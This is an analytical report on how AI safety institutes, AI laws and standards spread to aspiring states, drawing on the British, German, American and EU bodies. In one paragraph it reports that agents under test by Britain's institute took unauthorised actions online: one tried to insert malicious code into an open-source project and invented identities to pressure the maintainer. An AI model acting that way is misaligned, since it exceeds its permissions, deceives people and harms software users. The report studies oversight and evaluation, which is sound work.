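# How AI safety institutes and standards spread to aspiring states: symbolic adoption and real capacity

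## What is being copied, why states copy, and how to tell form from function

Since 2023, governments on every inhabited continent have announced public bodies, laws and standards for artificial intelligence. Many of them have no domestic company that builds the most advanced models, and most have based theirs on a foreign example, usually the safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023 or the European Union's AI Act. Some are aspiring states, meaning they adopt AI governance institutions partly to gain membership, investment or standing they do not yet have. These institutions may or may not be able to do their jobs.

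AI offices that look alike on a list can differ greatly in capacity, as Ghana and the European Union show. Ghana's government launched a national AI strategy in October 2023 that promised a Responsible AI Office, and the cabinet approved the strategy in February 2026. Two months later the office still did not exist, according to *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026), an opinion article by two former Bangladeshi civil servants. The EU's AI Office had around 140 staff, according to the same article.

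### The four things that spread

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as the original type: technical bodies inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. They mainly run safety evaluations, in which staff give a model a series of tasks to learn whether it could, for instance, help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. By October 2024, seven jurisdictions had an institute or something close to one. That November they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

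Unlike institutes, AI regulators and AI offices have legal power over companies. The EU AI Office is the usual model, but it is confusing to copy because it regulates and also, as Araujo and colleagues point out, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at meetings of safety institutes.

AI laws spread when governments copy their text. The EU AI Act took three years to make, but other governments can much more quickly borrow its categories, such as the "high-risk" system that needs an impact assessment. Some put these categories into a policy document without passing a statute, as Bangladesh did in early 2026.

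Technical standards are the least visible of the four. A standard sets out how a product should perform or how an organisation should run itself. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A standard has force only if someone checks, by test, inspection or audit, that products or organisations meet it, a process called conformity assessment. A country that adopts the text therefore also needs auditors or laboratories. The standards being copied can also be unfinished. The European bodies writing the standards that companies need to prove compliance with the AI Act missed their own deadline and, as of April 2026, were aiming for late that year.

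Some outward forms are much harder to copy than others. A national standards body can adopt an international text by a vote, and a parliament needs only a draft and a majority to pass a law. An institute needs people who can run evaluations, and AI companies also want to hire them. Standards and laws will therefore probably spread faster than working institutes.

### Why one government's choice affects another's

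Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice of policy changes the likelihood that others adopt it. Scholars usually cite the phrasing in *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), the opening article of a symposium on the spread of economic and political liberalism. It describes policy decisions in one country as "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries".

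Dozens of governments could write AI rules in the same two years without paying attention to one another, because their ministers had all watched the same chatbots arrive. *The Globalization of Liberalization* addressed the same problem in a study of how countries opened and closed their capital accounts and exchange-rate regimes. It found adoptions heavily clustered in time and place, then tested two explanations: that earlier adopters had changed the payoff from adopting, or that they had supplied information about it. It concluded that domestic explanations alone were insufficient. The adoption of AI institutions is plainly clustered too, but the reasons for the clustering still have to be tested case by case.

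Simmons and colleagues sorted the explanations for why states copy policies into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. In the AI cases, coercion mostly takes the milder form of conditionality, in which a state must adopt certain rules to receive a reward such as membership or funds.

Learning means that officials use their own or other countries' experience to decide what works. Evidence of learning would be a study of how the foreign original performed, dated before the decision to adopt, and a copy that leaves out whatever performed badly. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, reviewing the chapters of a volume on diffusion, doubted that governments learn in the fully rational way economics textbooks describe, because it demands too much information and inference. Learning is also doubtful for safety institutes because five jurisdictions followed Britain and the United States within eleven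 months, which left very little performance to study.

Competition works through investors and export markets. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) states the basic theory that countries try to attract investment and sell exports by lowering the cost of doing business. If competition were at work, a country would act soon after its closest rivals for investment, and its rules would suit the firms it hoped to attract. Garrett and colleagues found strong support for this mechanism where investors can link a policy directly to their returns, as with taxes and investor protections. A model-testing laboratory has no such direct link to returns. The basic theory predicts light rules and tax breaks, so it does not easily explain why a poor country would adopt a demanding law. Explaining that requires the further assumption that the government wants to look predictable and well run, which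 is the idea behind the signalling model.

Conditionality leaves the clearest documentary evidence. An accession chapter or loan agreement should state the condition, and the dates of adoption should follow the timetable of the reward. Effort should also decline when the reward becomes more distant or once the government has received it. *Policy Diffusion* raises a conceptual objection to treating coercion as diffusion, because diffusion is supposed to describe interdependent choices, while coercion implies that policy makers passively turn outside pressure into rules. The objection is weaker against conditionality because a government can refuse the reward, and the external incentives model of EU enlargement assumes that governments weigh the reward against the domestic disadvantages of complying.

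Emulation is copying something because respected states have it. Constructivist scholars trace it to international organisations and communities of experts, who define what a modern state ought to have. Its signs would be borrowed names and organisation charts, announcements timed to summits, and no discussion of whether the original worked or what local problem the copy would solve. Garrett and colleagues found strong support for emulation as well. It is hard to prove, though, because a government that tried to learn but did so hastily and badly would leave nearly the same signs. Testimony from the officials involved is better evidence than a resemblance between two documents.

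One adoption can involve several of these motives, and they can affect which parts of it are completed. A ministry that adopts a law to satisfy an outside assessor has reason to finish the parts the assessor checks, while one that copies for prestige has reason to finish the parts visitors see. An institution created for either reason may still work.

### How form spreads without function

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the basic account of why organisations adopt structures they do not use. Researchers who watched organisations had kept finding rules that staff broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything. These findings did not fit the standard theory, which held that formal structure (the chart of offices, posts, programmes and procedures) exists because it coordinates work efficiently.

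They answered that much formal structure comes from outside the organisation. Society holds shared beliefs about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department, a safety officer or a research unit. An organisation that adopts these elements gains legitimacy, which brings money and better odds of survival, whether or not the elements help with the work. One of their examples is a firm that employs economists. Possibly nobody reads or believes the economists' projections, but they make a plan more respectable to investors, and if the plan fails, the managers can use them to show that they were prudent.

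The adopted structure is general and the work is particular, so close inspection would keep exposing the mismatch. Managers deal with this by decoupling, which means keeping a lasting gap between an organisation's formal structure and its daily work. They delegate the work to professionals, keep goals vague and count activities instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients but avoid collecting cure rates. Decoupled organisations also try to minimise inspection, and accrediting agencies, boards and government departments help them because they tend to accept credentials at face value. Similarly, a donor or foreign ministry that wants an aspiring state to have a partner institute may not look closely at what the institute does.

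Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outputs are hard to judge, and they named schools, research units and government bureaucracies as examples. An AI safety institute fits this description because it does research inside a bureaucracy and its success would consist largely of harms that did not happen.

They took no position on whether such organisations are effective overall, but they noted that people who publicly commit to an institution's front often also commit to "making things work out backstage". On their account, an office that begins as ceremony could acquire a function because its staff take the ceremony seriously. Their article offers hypotheses but no data on how often that happens.

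DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited* (first published in 1983), attributed the similarity of organisations in the same field to three pressures. Coercive pressure is political and typically comes from whoever holds the money or the legal power. Mimetic pressure arises when nobody knows what works, which makes copying a respected organisation a defensible choice. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members carry the same training and idea of good practice from employer to employer. The first two correspond roughly to conditionality and emulation. The third raises a possibility that is easy to miss in the diffusion scholars' list, that the consultants, academics and agency staff who draft AI strategies in different capitals may belong to one small professional circle. DiMaggio and Powell expected dependence on a few funders, ambiguous goals and uncertain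 technology to affect how far organisations converge, and all three are present in AI governance in a country with little money.

Development economists later applied the idea to whole states. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) used the term "isomorphic mimicry" for gaining legitimacy by looking like a working institution rather than working like one. Their clearest example is the Solomon Islands, where a foreign assistance mission spent millions of dollars on a courthouse and a jail after the violence of the early 2000s. The courthouse was used twice in its first year. The jail held a handful of inmates, magistrates visited infrequently, and the backlog of about 800 cases kept growing.

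Mozambique is a subtler case and probably a better guide to AI policy. Its government rewrote its public finance laws and installed a modern information system, and it scored higher on the scorecard that donors use than every other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. When Pritchett and colleagues separated the scorecard's items, those on changes in law and procedure averaged a B, while those on what officials did in practice averaged a C. Officials in the line ministries told researchers that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

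Donors have reason to prefer form to function, because training sessions and enacted reforms are easy to count, while changes in how a ministry behaves are slow and hard to attribute. When the copied organisation then disappoints, the natural responses are to write a better policy, train the staff, run the project through a separate unit or spend more, but each can leave the organisation unchanged. Pritchett and colleagues added a second process, premature load bearing, in which outsiders give a new body tasks that are too complex for it too early, and the strain discredits the reform.

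The result, in their terms, is a capability trap, in which a state goes through reform after reform and its ability to carry out policy barely improves. They illustrated it with arithmetic. On a scale from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore), Myanmar scored 2.5 for government effectiveness in 2008. Even if it had started from the bottom at independence sixty years before, it had gained only 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year, and so

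$$\frac{10 - 2.5}{1.5/60} = 300 \text{ years}$$

would pass before it reached Singapore's level. For the fifteen weakest countries the average over three such indicators was 672 years. These figures should not be read as forecasts. They draw a straight line through a single score, and the scores are themselves outsiders' judgements. The companion finding carries more weight: in a set of country risk ratings from 1985 to 2009, the median country's rate of improvement in bureaucratic quality was zero.

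Pritchett and colleagues objected to copying in work that depends on many discretionary decisions by officials, such as judging, teaching and regulating. They did not object to copying a vaccine, which works the same way everywhere, or a method of stopping hyperinflation, since there are only so many. AI governance includes both kinds of work. A test suite is a set of files, and an engineer in Nairobi can run it much as an engineer in London does. Deciding that a result is bad enough to hold up a government contract, and enforcing that decision, requires discretion. *Looking like a state*, a book chapter by Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, describes mimicry as the condition in which "looks like" substitutes for "does". For an AI institute, this substitution is most likely in deciding and enforcing, rather than in running the tests.

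### Capacity and authority

A lack of either capacity or authority can keep a body from doing its task. Capacity is the staff, money, equipment and access that the task requires. Authority is the legal power to demand information or compel a change.

The first safety institutes had capacity but no authority. By 2024, Britain had put about £100 million and dozens of researchers into its institute, which still had no regulatory power to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. Such an institute needs the goodwill of the companies it tests, and Araujo and colleagues report critics' concern that this closeness could affect its impartiality.

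Bangladesh's AI policy would produce the reverse. It proposes seven regulatory bodies, mandatory impact assessments for high-risk systems and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers. Chowdhury and Das, who both worked in the country's civil service, expect one of these bodies, the National Data Governance Authority, to open with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most without a background in machine learning. The staffing is a forecast, and the powers are still only proposals.

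Rich countries, too, can have AI laws before they have the institutions to apply them. The AI Act required all 27 EU member states to reach a set of governance milestones by August 2025, but only eight had formally designated their national enforcement bodies.

In one session, a parliament can give an institute the authority it lacks, but it cannot legislate capacity, which takes years of hiring to build.

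### The capacity test

The capacity test was devised for this report and has no standing in the literature. It consists of five questions, asked of every case, and for each question there is a document that would settle the answer.

A body's legal basis is the statute, decree or cabinet order that created it. A strategy that promises an office does not count. The clause on powers needs to be read separately, because a body can exist in law without the right to demand anything from anyone.

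The executed budget, which a treasury draws up after the year has ended, shows how much money an institute has spent. Announced sums and budget allocations are poor substitutes. Mozambique's budget documents were exemplary, but the execution of its budget remained largely opaque.

One measure of an institute's capacity is the number of technical staff in post, meaning people who can run a model evaluation or judge someone else's. This number can be taken from a staff list or payroll, but not from an organisation chart, which may include vacant posts. Officials on temporary loan count if they can do the work, with a note that they may leave.

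What technical work has the institute published? The document to look for is an evaluation report that names the system tested, the method and the result in enough detail for an outsider to check. Strategies, memoranda of understanding and conference programmes are not technical output. A good institute can do badly on this question, because a team that has tested whether a model helps with biological weapons has sound reasons to withhold the details. A published summary earns partial credit.

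Which decisions has that work changed? Answering this requires documents showing the decision before and after, and some evidence connecting the change to the report. For example, a ministry might reject a tender, a company might delay a release, or a regulator might rewrite its guidance. This is the hardest of the five questions to answer, since officials seldom record whose report persuaded them and a company may have planned the change anyway. It also comes closest to testing function. Pritchett and colleagues saw promise in Cash on Delivery aid for a similar reason. The donor and government agree on a target, the government chooses how to pursue it, and the donor pays once a third party has verified the result.

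A country can do well on the five questions without a body that has "institute" in its name. Dutch schools perform at or slightly above the average for rich countries without the large central school service that most of those countries run, and a country might similarly have a university or telecoms regulator do its AI testing. Combining the answers into a single score would be misleading, because a body with a strong statute but no engineers could score the same as one with engineers but no statute, even though they need different things.

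Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that a decoupled organisation will avoid producing records that would expose it, so documents that stay missing are mildly suspicious. But ordinary secrecy and bad filing can also explain missing documents, so "not found" is a different answer from "no".

### An invented example

Suppose a fictional country, Tarvia, announces an AI safety institute at an international summit. The minister speaks of 25 posts and a $4 million budget. Eighteen months later, a researcher asks for the documents.

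| Question | Document | What the researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministerial order | The institute exists as a unit of the digital ministry. It may request information and cannot compel it. |
| Money spent | Executed budget | $600,000 of the $4 million, most of it on rent and a launch conference. |
| Technical staff in post | Staff list | Nine people, two of them technical. One of the two is a university lecturer on loan. |
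| Published technical output | Evaluation report | One report, with method and results. A freely available chatbot model refused most dangerous medical requests in English and complied with many of the same requests in Tarvian. |
| Decisions changed | Procurement minutes, before and after | The health ministry had approved the model for a patient helpline. It withdrew the approval and cited the report. |

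Tarvia's institute is less well funded than its announcement suggests, but the last two rows show that it is more than the façade its budget and staff list suggest. Two people did work that no foreign laboratory was likely to do, because it needed speakers of Tarvian, and that work changed what happened to patients. The institute's lack of legal power did no harm here, since the model was free to download and the buyer was another ministry. It would matter if the institute wanted to test a company's unreleased system. The institute's record also depends heavily on one lecturer, and if the university recalls her, the fourth and fifth answers may never improve.

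The result of the test depends heavily on when it is applied. After four months, the same institute would have had an order, a rented office and nothing to show under the last two questions, and a researcher could not have told it apart from an institute that was never going to do anything. A new body may fail only because it is young. Decoupling is by definition a lasting gap, so researchers need to date every answer and repeat the test later to establish it. Youth becomes a weaker explanation as the years pass. Indonesia's government called for an AI Ethics Council in its 2020 strategy, and Chowdhury and Das report that there was still no council in April 2026.

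## What a working evaluation office needs: Britain's institute and Germany's copy

Governments that want an AI safety institute usually model it on Britain's, so its funding, staff and methods are a fair standard for judging the copies. Germany decided in June 2026 to build one on the British model. It is a rich country with strong universities and an established cybersecurity agency, so whatever proves difficult there will probably be harder in an aspiring state.

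### Britain's institute and its resources

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. On 14 February 2025 the science ministry renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would concentrate on the most serious risks, not bias or freedom of speech. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) interpreted the institute's partnership with a defence ministry laboratory as a turn towards military uses. In 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The institute has no founding statute, so ministers could make these changes without asking Parliament to amend one. Henry de Zoete, who had helped to plan the institute and the summit as an adviser to Sunak, became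 its director in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*).

The British institute has a budget of £66 million a year, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis of the German plan. It also has priority access to computing power and pays better than the rest of the civil service. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million to test new AI systems and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The chancellor confirmed the sum in his Budget (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). The Treasury described the £120 million as one investment, but gave a yearly figure for a unit studying AI and jobs in the same package, so the £120 million should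 not be added to the institute's annual budget. Both figures are also allocations, while the capacity test is based on what a body has spent.

### From an agreement to a published finding

The institute needs a developer's consent to evaluate an unreleased model. Many of the leading companies have voluntarily agreed to share models before release. The institute has no statutory power over developers, so a company that dislikes the terms can decline.

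Once evaluators have access to a model, they must choose the test conditions. Commercial models have safeguards that make them refuse dangerous requests, and an evaluator who gets only refusals learns about the safeguards but little about what the model could do without them. Evaluators therefore often test frontier models, the most capable ones, with safeguards reduced and with tools and internet access switched on, as Wählisch (2026) explains in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*.

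The evaluators also need somewhere to run the test. For hacking skills, they use a cyber range, a simulated computer network. The model works as an agent, taking many steps on its own, and staff record how far into the network it gets. They repeat the attempt because the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Staff also have to read the logs, because the model may have succeeded through a flaw in the range or failed because a tool was broken. Kahn writes that the British institute is one of the few organisations to maintain several ranges.

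The results go to the developer, which often publishes them in the model's technical report. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*, the institute became known internationally for its pre-release tests of Anthropic's Mythos series and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The procedure has no compulsory step after that, even when the tests reveal a dangerous capability. Wählisch points out that a company can cite government testing without disclosing what the testers found or how it responded, and that an institute that criticises a provider too forcefully may lose access to its next model. Outsiders therefore have trouble answering the capacity test's fifth question, about changes to decisions, even for the best-resourced institute of its kind. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Britain's government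 said in October 2026 that it was examining stronger legal protections against AI risks. These may or may not include powers for the institute.

Evaluations can also go wrong. In July 2026, agents the institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The institute's staff had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. They found the problem themselves, disclosed it and set out to change their testing practices. An office with a tenth of the budget would face the same risk and have fewer staff to notice problems.

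Access to models is the hardest part of the British arrangement to copy. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, an article from a German research centre, reports that the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to take part when Anthropic released Claude Mythos in 2026. Skill is one explanation, since a developer gains more from testers who can find problems, and diplomacy is another. In October, Britain's AI minister said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with the developers and the US government, which suggests that a foreign institute may need goodwill in Washington as well as in the companies. An aspiring state can slowly hire skilled testers, but it has much less control over whether it gets that goodwill.

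### Bletchley, Seoul and the Network

The British design spread through summits. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the first after Bletchley, ten countries and the EU endorsed a statement of intent to support such institutes and build networks between them. The statement gave the institutes the modest role of facilitating safety research, testing and guidance for commercially or publicly available AI systems.

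The Network followed in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as founding members. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul statement but did not become founding members in their own right. Kenya had not endorsed it and joined the Network before it had a national institute, so membership did not prove that a government had a laboratory.

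In December 2025 the members gave the Network its present name, which replaces "safety" and "institutes" with references to measurement, evaluation and science. Britain had removed "safety" from its institute's name that February, and the Trump administration did the same to the American institute later in 2025. By August 2026 Kahn had counted at least ten further bodies modelled on the British institute. The model had changed somewhat between 2024 and 2026, so what governments copied depended partly on when they copied it.

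### Germany's decision

Germany endorsed the Seoul statement in May 2024 but took more than two years to act on it. The AI model Claude Mythos seems to have sped up the decision. It found software security holes, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades, and Germans began to debate whether attackers could use it against the country's banks. The federal government had no access to the model at first, as dpa-AFX reported in *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, chaired by the chancellor, decided to set up an institute. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, cited Britain's institute as an example to follow and promised world-class experts who would quickly test systems such as Mythos and advise the government on them.

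By the earlier criteria for telling learning from emulation, Germany looks closer to learning than the governments that followed Britain within a year. It had a specific problem and more than two years of British work to study. It also made little show of the launch. The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August without a photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. Some of the advice Germany received was still simply to imitate Britain. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, came with a call to follow the British approach as closely as possible.

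The institute, AISI Deutschland, is for now a "virtual" institution built around two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms and energy networks, handles safety. In early August the digital ministry reportedly said that this core was already operating and in contact with the British and French institutes.

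#### An unsettled scope

The council's decision seems to deal mainly with cybersecurity. The ministries have since announced a wider second phase, in which the institute would assess the opportunities of AI as well as its risks and pass security findings to companies and civil society. They have not fully specified the limits of its remit in that phase.

The word "safety" has more than one meaning in the plan. dpa-AFX illustrated the Federal Network Agency's half of the work with failures of particular products: a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that misses a tumour. The British institute works on whether a general model could escape its operators' control or help someone make a biological weapon, and Pralle and colleagues report that German proposals would have the new institute do the same. An engineer who tests braking software would not necessarily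 know how to test for either of these risks. Germany could end up with an institute that has the same name as Britain's but does substantially different work.

Groups outside the government openly disagree about what the institute should cover. Bitkom wants a research mandate confined to systemic risks from frontier models and says other bodies already deal competently with labour law, consumer protection, data protection and ethics. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want the remit to extend to privacy, human oversight and AI in employment, healthcare and policing. Which models to include is also likely to be disputed. Pralle and colleagues would include specialised systems such as genome models that could help design pathogens, but concede that a broad definition could overextend the institute.

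This uncertainty matters because a developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model wants to know if it is dealing with scientists or with a future regulator. The current arrangement does little to reassure developers, since the Federal Network Agency is also the central authority for enforcing the EU's AI Act in Germany. A developer might fear that the agency would ask the European Commission to act on information the developer had shared voluntarily. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies and keep information about individual developers to itself.

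Wählisch sees the opposite danger, that the institute's research may be impressive but change nothing if no authority has to act when it finds a serious threat. He wants the government to decide in advance who can demand corrective action and when the agencies must become involved. Germany will probably have to give up some of the institute's access or some of its effect. Even if the institute kept routine results confidential and passed on only the alarming ones, those are the results a developer would most like to keep from a regulator. Germany's declared choice of a purely non-regulatory institute favours access.

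#### Public pay and the company form

A German budget rule, the ban on preferential treatment (*Besserstellungsverbot*), stops bodies that depend on federal funding from paying staff more than comparable federal employees. An institute under that rule would have to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for the same people while offering civil service salaries.

One way around the pay ban is to set the institute up as a GmbH, a limited liability company, with the federal government as the only shareholder. More than a year before the council's decision, Kira, a centre that studies AI risks, recommended this form in *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. The precedent is SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions, which is a GmbH with its own statute. Section 5 of the statute lets SPRIND itself decide on an exemption from the pay ban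 where there are compelling reasons. Section 3 lets it manage 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation more freely and carry the money over into later years, which would suit an institute whose priorities may change within weeks.

The government would keep control as the owner. It would appoint the executive director, could issue instructions and would have broad rights to information. Pralle and colleagues favour the GmbH, but they say its advantages depend on parliament writing the exemptions into a law rather than on the legal form itself, and that a public body with the same exemptions might do as well. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term structure.

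Other governments with rigid pay scales may want to copy the proposal for a state company that sets its own salaries. They would need to copy the auditing too, because the freedom to pay engineers more could also be used to overpay the minister's friends.

Most of the German proposals put funding at €60 million to at least €75 million a year. Bitkom asks for at least the British level of £66 million, which is roughly €76 million at about €1.15 to the pound.

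#### Where to put it

Politicians lobbied for several cities to host the institute. The state of Saarland offered to help with the rent and pointed to Saarbrücken's research centres in AI and information security. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and members of parliament proposed Dresden and Darmstadt. The government chose Berlin for the first phase, reportedly to keep the institute near the ministries it will advise, and appears not to have settled the location for the second.

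Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin for both phases. Advising ministers involves short-notice analysis and perhaps classified papers, which are easier to handle close to the ministries, and the capital may be an easier place to recruit. The case for Saarbrücken rests partly on Germany's habit of spreading federal bodies around the country, a legitimate regional policy that has little to do with testing models. If the institute moves to another city for the second phase, some of its new staff may not go.

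### Washington and Brussels

The American institute, one of the two originals, has weakened considerably. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on American competitiveness. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

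The centre lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns left in April within days of his appointment, after the White House realised he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was filling in. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

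Two former officials anonymously told the Associated Press that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could soften the findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more money. Either way, an institute that was a model for other countries in 2024 would do badly on the question about published output two years later.

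The EU's AI Office has about 140 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and policy officers as well as technical specialists, so the total is a poor guide to how many could run a cyber range. Unlike Britain's institute, the office has a legal basis for demanding information from developers, though its enforcement powers over general-purpose models were not due to begin until August 2026. In June, when the EU was seeking access to frontier models for cybersecurity tests, The Decoder found no official word of any successful cooperation with Anthropic or OpenAI. This doesn't show that the powers are ineffective, since they had not yet taken effect. But for the Mythos release at least, Britain's institute gained access ahead of the AI Office, even though it had no power to require it.

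### What a small team would cost

Most aspiring states could not afford an institute like Britain's and do not need one. It is more useful to ask what they would need to keep producing competent evaluations, mainly of models already on sale, for ministries that want to buy them.

The estimate below is for a team of ten. It assumes average pay of £100,000, plus a quarter for pensions and payroll taxes, so each person costs £125,000. Testing one model is assumed to involve 500 short tasks at £5 an attempt and 50 long ones at £100 an attempt, each run ten times:

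$$(500 \times 10 \times £5) + (50 \times 10 \times £100) = £75{,}000$$

All of these prices are round-number assumptions. None comes from an employer's payroll or a supplier's price list. A government should replace them with its own figures.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Four people, who design tests and interpret results | £500,000 |
| Engineers | Three people, who build and run the test systems | £375,000 |
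| Security staff | Two people, who isolate the systems and watch live tests | £250,000 |
| Head of team | One person, who negotiates access and briefs ministers | £125,000 |
| Compute and model use | Six models at £75,000 each | £450,000 |
| Premises and isolated servers | Flat sum | £300,000 |
| Access before release | No fee, but the developer must agree | £0 |
| **Total** | | **£2,000,000** |

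The staffing numbers are also judgements. The office needs at least two security staff so that one can be ill or on holiday while a test is running, and the British incident in July is a reason not to hire fewer. With four evaluators, the team can lose one and keep working.

If the office had to double salaries to attract anyone, staff would cost £2.5 million and the total would rise to £3.25 million. That is still about 5 per cent of the British institute's yearly budget and less than half of what the American centre receives. It would not pay for several cyber ranges or a biology laboratory, but many governments could afford it, and a donor could cover it. Finding the ten people could take years, far longer than the days needed to buy the compute.

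### Why staff are the limit

Competition from private employers makes it hard to staff an evaluation office. Pralle and colleagues cite a report by Rise, a payroll company, that pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) has risen by 45 per cent since 2023. One payroll company's figure is weak evidence for the size of the increase, but a rise is consistent with Britain's practice of paying its institute's staff outside the normal civil service structure, which German advisers want to copy. The pay gap may be wider in a poorer country, since a good engineer can emigrate or work remotely for a foreign firm, and the salary needed to keep her could exceed the minister's.

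Governments often respond by borrowing officials from other agencies, which gets an office open quickly. Germany's nucleus borrowed from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, which already employ specialists, and Bangladesh's planned data authority would probably do the same. But seconded officials eventually return to their agencies. If a secondment lasts a year and an official needs most of that year to become useful at evaluation, the home agency gets most of the benefit of the training.

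Security rules narrow the choice of staff further. Bitkom wants a law that would give the German institute access to classified material in the medium term, and it also wants staff with international reputations. These aims may conflict, because governments usually find it easier to clear their own citizens. Burns's removal in Washington is a starker case. Most of the people who best understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them, so a government that treats this experience as disqualifying has few candidates left.

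An evaluation office also needs a supply of graduates. German politicians could argue over which of five or six cities should host an institute because each had research centres, technology companies or federal agencies. Many aspiring states don't have even one such city. And in a ministry with no engineers, nobody can tell a strong candidate from a weak one with a good CV.

Anyone can test a model that is on sale or free to download, so the number of competent people decides how much of this work an office can do. For unreleased models, access may be the tighter limit, since Germany has plenty of engineers and still could not get Mythos at first. The two limits are connected, because a developer has little reason to show an unreleased model to an office that has never published a competent test of a released one.

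### Whether shared tools lower the threshold

A small state does not have to build everything itself. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and members of the Network have run joint testing exercises. The argument is that if one institute writes the tests and another supplies the software, a newcomer needs only a few people to run the tests.

The argument is partly right. If shared software replaced two of the three engineers and shared tests replaced two of the four evaluators, the team would shrink from ten people to six and the estimated cost would fall from £2 million to £1.5 million. The smaller team would also be much easier to recruit. An office that tested only chatbots without tools or internet access could probably manage with fewer security staff as well.

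The remaining posts, however, are hard to fill. Staff must notice when a translated test no longer measures the same thing, decide whether a bad result justifies cancelling a purchase, and defend that decision to a minister who has already announced the purchase. Joint testing can help staff learn to do this, but the institute has to hire them first. Institutes also find it hard to pool agreements on access before release, because a developer that trusts one institute with an unreleased model has not agreed to show it to the others.

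France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security instead brings together four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. It is not a separate legal entity. This arrangement avoids competing with them for staff, but it only works in a country that already has such organisations.

Wählisch suggests that the German institute advise national authorities on how to challenge assessments produced by AI companies or foreign institutes. This task would suit a very small office even better. Two or three good people could do it without a cyber range. They would ask whether the tests covered the local language, how many attempts the model had and whether the version tested was the one on sale.

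They would still depend on what others publish. Pralle and colleagues warn that until Germany builds its own capacity, it will rely heavily on what partner institutes are willing to share. A small state that had planned its work around American reports would have found by August 2026 that they were no longer appearing.

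## Serbia and Ukraine: AI rules as part of joining the European Union

A country that wants to join the European Union has far less choice about adopting the AI Act than Germany had about creating an institute like Britain's. A new member must apply all EU law from the day it joins, unless its accession treaty gives it extra time. Accession is therefore the clearest case of conditionality in AI governance. It is also one of the best documented, because EU officials record each candidate's progress every year.

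Serbia and Ukraine are both candidates for EU membership, but Ukraine is moving much faster. Serbia has been negotiating since 2014 and made no substantive progress in the past year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress*. Ukraine applied four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 and began negotiating on most of EU law between June and October 2026.

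### How accession transmits rules

The EU divides the body of law that new members must adopt, the *acquis*, into 35 chapters for negotiation and groups most of these into six clusters. The AI Act comes mainly under chapter 10 (digital transformation and media) in cluster 3. But it also relies on the EU's general system for certifying and inspecting products, which belongs to chapter 1 (free movement of goods) in cluster 2, so a digital ministry cannot do all the preparation alone.

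The process begins with screening, in which officials from the Commission and the candidate country compare the country's laws with the EU's, chapter by chapter. The member states must then agree unanimously to open a cluster of chapters. They can set benchmarks that the candidate must meet before a cluster opens, and others that it must meet before they provisionally close a chapter. Closure is provisional because the EU can return to a chapter if EU law changes or the candidate backslides.

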